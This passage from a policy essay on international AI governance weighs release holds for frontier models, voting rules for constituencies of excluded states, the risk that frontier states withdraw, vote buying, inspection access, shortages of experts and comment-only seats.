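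A 30-day hold would take up about a third of the 93-day lag, and a 90-day hold nearly all of it. By then, people might be able to download a model as good as the one the board was holding. The developer would have lost its lead while excluded states gained little safety. A 90-day hold therefore makes sense only if the treaty also covers open-weight developers, or if the danger lies in a field such as cyber attacks, where the lag is longer.

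These comparisons are rough. The lags are counted from a closed model's public release, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If open-weight developers learn from released closed models, a hold on release would slow those developers too. But another closed developer could be much less than 93 days behind. Holding back one American model might just give the lead to a Chinese company or an American rival, so a hold should apply to every model above the same level.

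Delaying a release by 30 days may be enough to prevent some damage. Epoch AI found that an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. During the hold, a software company could send out fixes it had already written, and a ministry could make sure its offices installed them. A hospital that updates its machines once a year would need much longer. A hold of any length would help only if excluded states learned which systems were at risk, so the right to delay a release should come with a right to the relevant test results.

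The treaty would also have to limit repeated holds. If each of the 12 constituencies could impose a 30-day hold, together they could delay a model for 360 days, which is longer than any lag in the table and close to a veto for a frontier developer. Copying the Global Environment Facility, where one objection can delay a decision for months, would cause a similar problem. Allowing only one hold per release, and requiring four constituencies to request it together, would avoid both problems.

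### Would frontier states leave?

Frontier states may refuse to join a body in which others can outvote them, or leave the first time they lose a vote. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global safeguards but needs the support of the United States and China. President Trump rejected any such scheme in September, which suggests that their support will be hard to win.

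American companies also have alternatives. Görgen writes that on 29 September their executives signed a commitment at the White House that recommends internal controls and has outside auditors report to a committee. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta explained that this committee would be each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been planning their own standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027. The more power a treaty gave excluded states, the more attractive these arrangements would look to frontier states.

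But leaving would also hurt a frontier state, because its developers need chips, chipmaking machines, data centres and foreign customers, and other countries control some of these. A frontier state that leaves may still need to buy from supplier states, which is one reason to give them their own seats. Aarne and Petrie's chips could make leaving harder still, because they would lock if the departing state had no valid rules to install. But a government would first have to accept such chips, and one that secretly found a way around the locks could then refuse to extend everybody else's rules.

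The World Internet Conference proposes regularly assessing how well countries take part in AI governance and linking the results to their international reputation, to discourage arbitrary withdrawals. Such assessments might influence a government that wants to look cooperative, but would probably have little effect on one that openly rejects the scheme.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that states may also accept majority decisions because each is unsure whether it will be outvoted. The United States and China have little such uncertainty today. Countries such as France or Japan, which might build frontier models or fall further behind, have more reason to accept a rule that protects both states that build them and states that do not.

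The risk of exit is therefore a strong argument against giving excluded states a permanent veto over American and Chinese AI, but a weaker one against a single 30-day hold. The seabed authority's history also shows the danger of conceding too early. Developing states gave up much of their voting power in 1994, partly to win over the United States, which still has not joined. An AI treaty could withhold each frontier state's special votes until that state ratifies.

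### Bought votes and traded vetoes

A frontier state could offer a poor government aid for its vote, or threaten to cut off that government's access to AI models. How well this works depends partly on how many votes the frontier state needs. If the suppliers are on its side, it has to win over three constituencies to raise a limit by simple majority, six under a two-thirds rule and seven under voting by groups. If any four constituencies can start a 30-day hold, the frontier state has to persuade nine of the 12 not to join one to prevent it.

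The rules inside a constituency matter just as much. If one representative casts a single vote for 15 countries, a frontier state has to persuade only the representative's government. It would have to persuade more governments if the representative had to record each country's position separately, as in a formal vote at the Global Environment Facility. Secret ballots would also make it harder for the frontier state to check whether a government had kept its side of a deal, but they would prevent that government's citizens from checking how it voted.

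Excluded states might also sell their votes. A government could block a higher limit until it received debt relief, then drop its objection even though the model had not changed. Diplomats often make such trades, and for a poor country debt relief may be worth more than a small reduction in AI risk. The trade harms other countries, which bear the risk but get none of the debt relief.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes allowing vetoes over military uses of AI research only when the facts meet conditions set in advance, with a collective decision and a right of appeal. Similarly, an AI treaty could let constituencies block a release only if the model had failed a named test or the developer had refused to run it. A government could still cite a failed test and then accept money to withdraw its objection, but it could no longer block a model that had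 passed every test. The frontier state would also pay less to lift a short hold than a veto, because it could wait for the hold to end.

### Secret evidence and missing experts

Board members rarely need to see secret evidence about a training run. They need to know whether the run stayed under the limit and whether the model passed its tests. They cannot judge this themselves when the evidence is a trade secret or comes from spies, so they need to trust the people who checked. Frontier states will not want to show model weights to 12 constituencies that each represent a dozen or more governments.

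Scher and colleagues' draft gives technical staff supervised access to training data and forbids inspectors from taking away storage devices or data. A small team of inspectors chosen by the constituencies could work under the same conditions and report only whether the developer had complied. Without such a team, excluded states would depend on what American and Chinese inspectors told them.

Aarne and Petrie describe a technical solution for countries that distrust each other. Two security processors, one from each rival bloc, would govern each AI chip, which would lock if their outputs did not match. Countries outside both blocs could trust the result as long as they trusted the blocs not to collude against them. Excluded states in an AI treaty might worry about such collusion, since Washington and Beijing could both prefer to hide a breach that would turn other members against the treaty.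 Their own inspectors would therefore still be useful.

The shortage of experts is harder to solve. Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, an essay by a former insider at the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes senior officials from developing countries who oversaw fields in which their governments had few specialists at home. The essay predicts the same problem for the UN's scientific panel on AI. More than two-thirds of the panel's 40 members come from rich countries or hold a second nationality there, and most studied at elite universities in North America and Europe.

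Small states also struggle to attend. Many small island and African states were absent when the General Assembly voted on the panel's members. Their small missions may have had nobody free, though the essay interprets the absences as quiet dissatisfaction. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists differences in diplomatic capacity and interests, along with procedural rules, among the reasons some states participate more than others in the UN's work on AI.

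Sharing staff would help more than asking each government to hire its own. The two African constituencies at the Global Fund already have a joint office, and 12 AI constituencies could jointly fund one technical team. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) recommends dedicated funds for travel, local research and policy work, and suggests bonds to finance AI research in developing countries. If the body's regular budget paid for a shared team, no single donor could cut off the money after an unwelcome vote.

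A lack of experts is a good reason not to ask excluded states to rule on every training run, but a weaker reason to deny them a vote on inspections or access programmes. It is also a weaker reason to deny them a vote on how much time their hospitals need before a release, because their health ministries are the experts on that question.

### The case for a seat without a vote

A large advantage of a comment-only seat is that frontier states might agree to it soon. It could also bring useful information. If OpenAI had been required to report the break-in to an international body as soon as it found out, Australia might have heard in August, and other governments could have checked their own systems. A small state might also speak more freely than it would vote, because nobody has a reason to buy or coerce a vote it doesn't have.

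Advice can change a product even when the developer is free to ignore it. The political theorist Hélène Landemore cites a 2023 project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a model on principles collected from about 1,000 Americans. In some areas it was less biased than the model that followed the company's own principles. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes a worldwide consultation to produce a set of principles without legal force. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which many governments violate but which has given campaigners and other states a common standard to cite. She is writing about ordinary people, but a joint statement from 12 constituencies could work the same way.

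But the declaration gained its influence over decades, while a frontier model may have open-weight rivals within months. Sahoo and colleagues also object that an institution may treat consultation as a substitute for changing its decision. A frontier state could say that it had consulted the whole world and then release the model unchanged. Their mathematical model is less convincing than this argument. In a chain of six actors who each cooperate with 95 percent probability, only 13 percent of responsibility can be enforced, compared with 100 percent under a veto. The 100 percent is an assumption, however, so the mathematical model cannot show that vetoes work.

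Comments would be harder to ignore if excluded states received test results before a release and developers had to answer their questions in writing, with both questions and answers made public. Even so, Ghana and Tunisia's comment-only seats at the atomic agency did not win Africa its votes. Excluded states that accept such seats in an AI body could therefore ask that the treaty set a date when those seats gain the power to request a hold.
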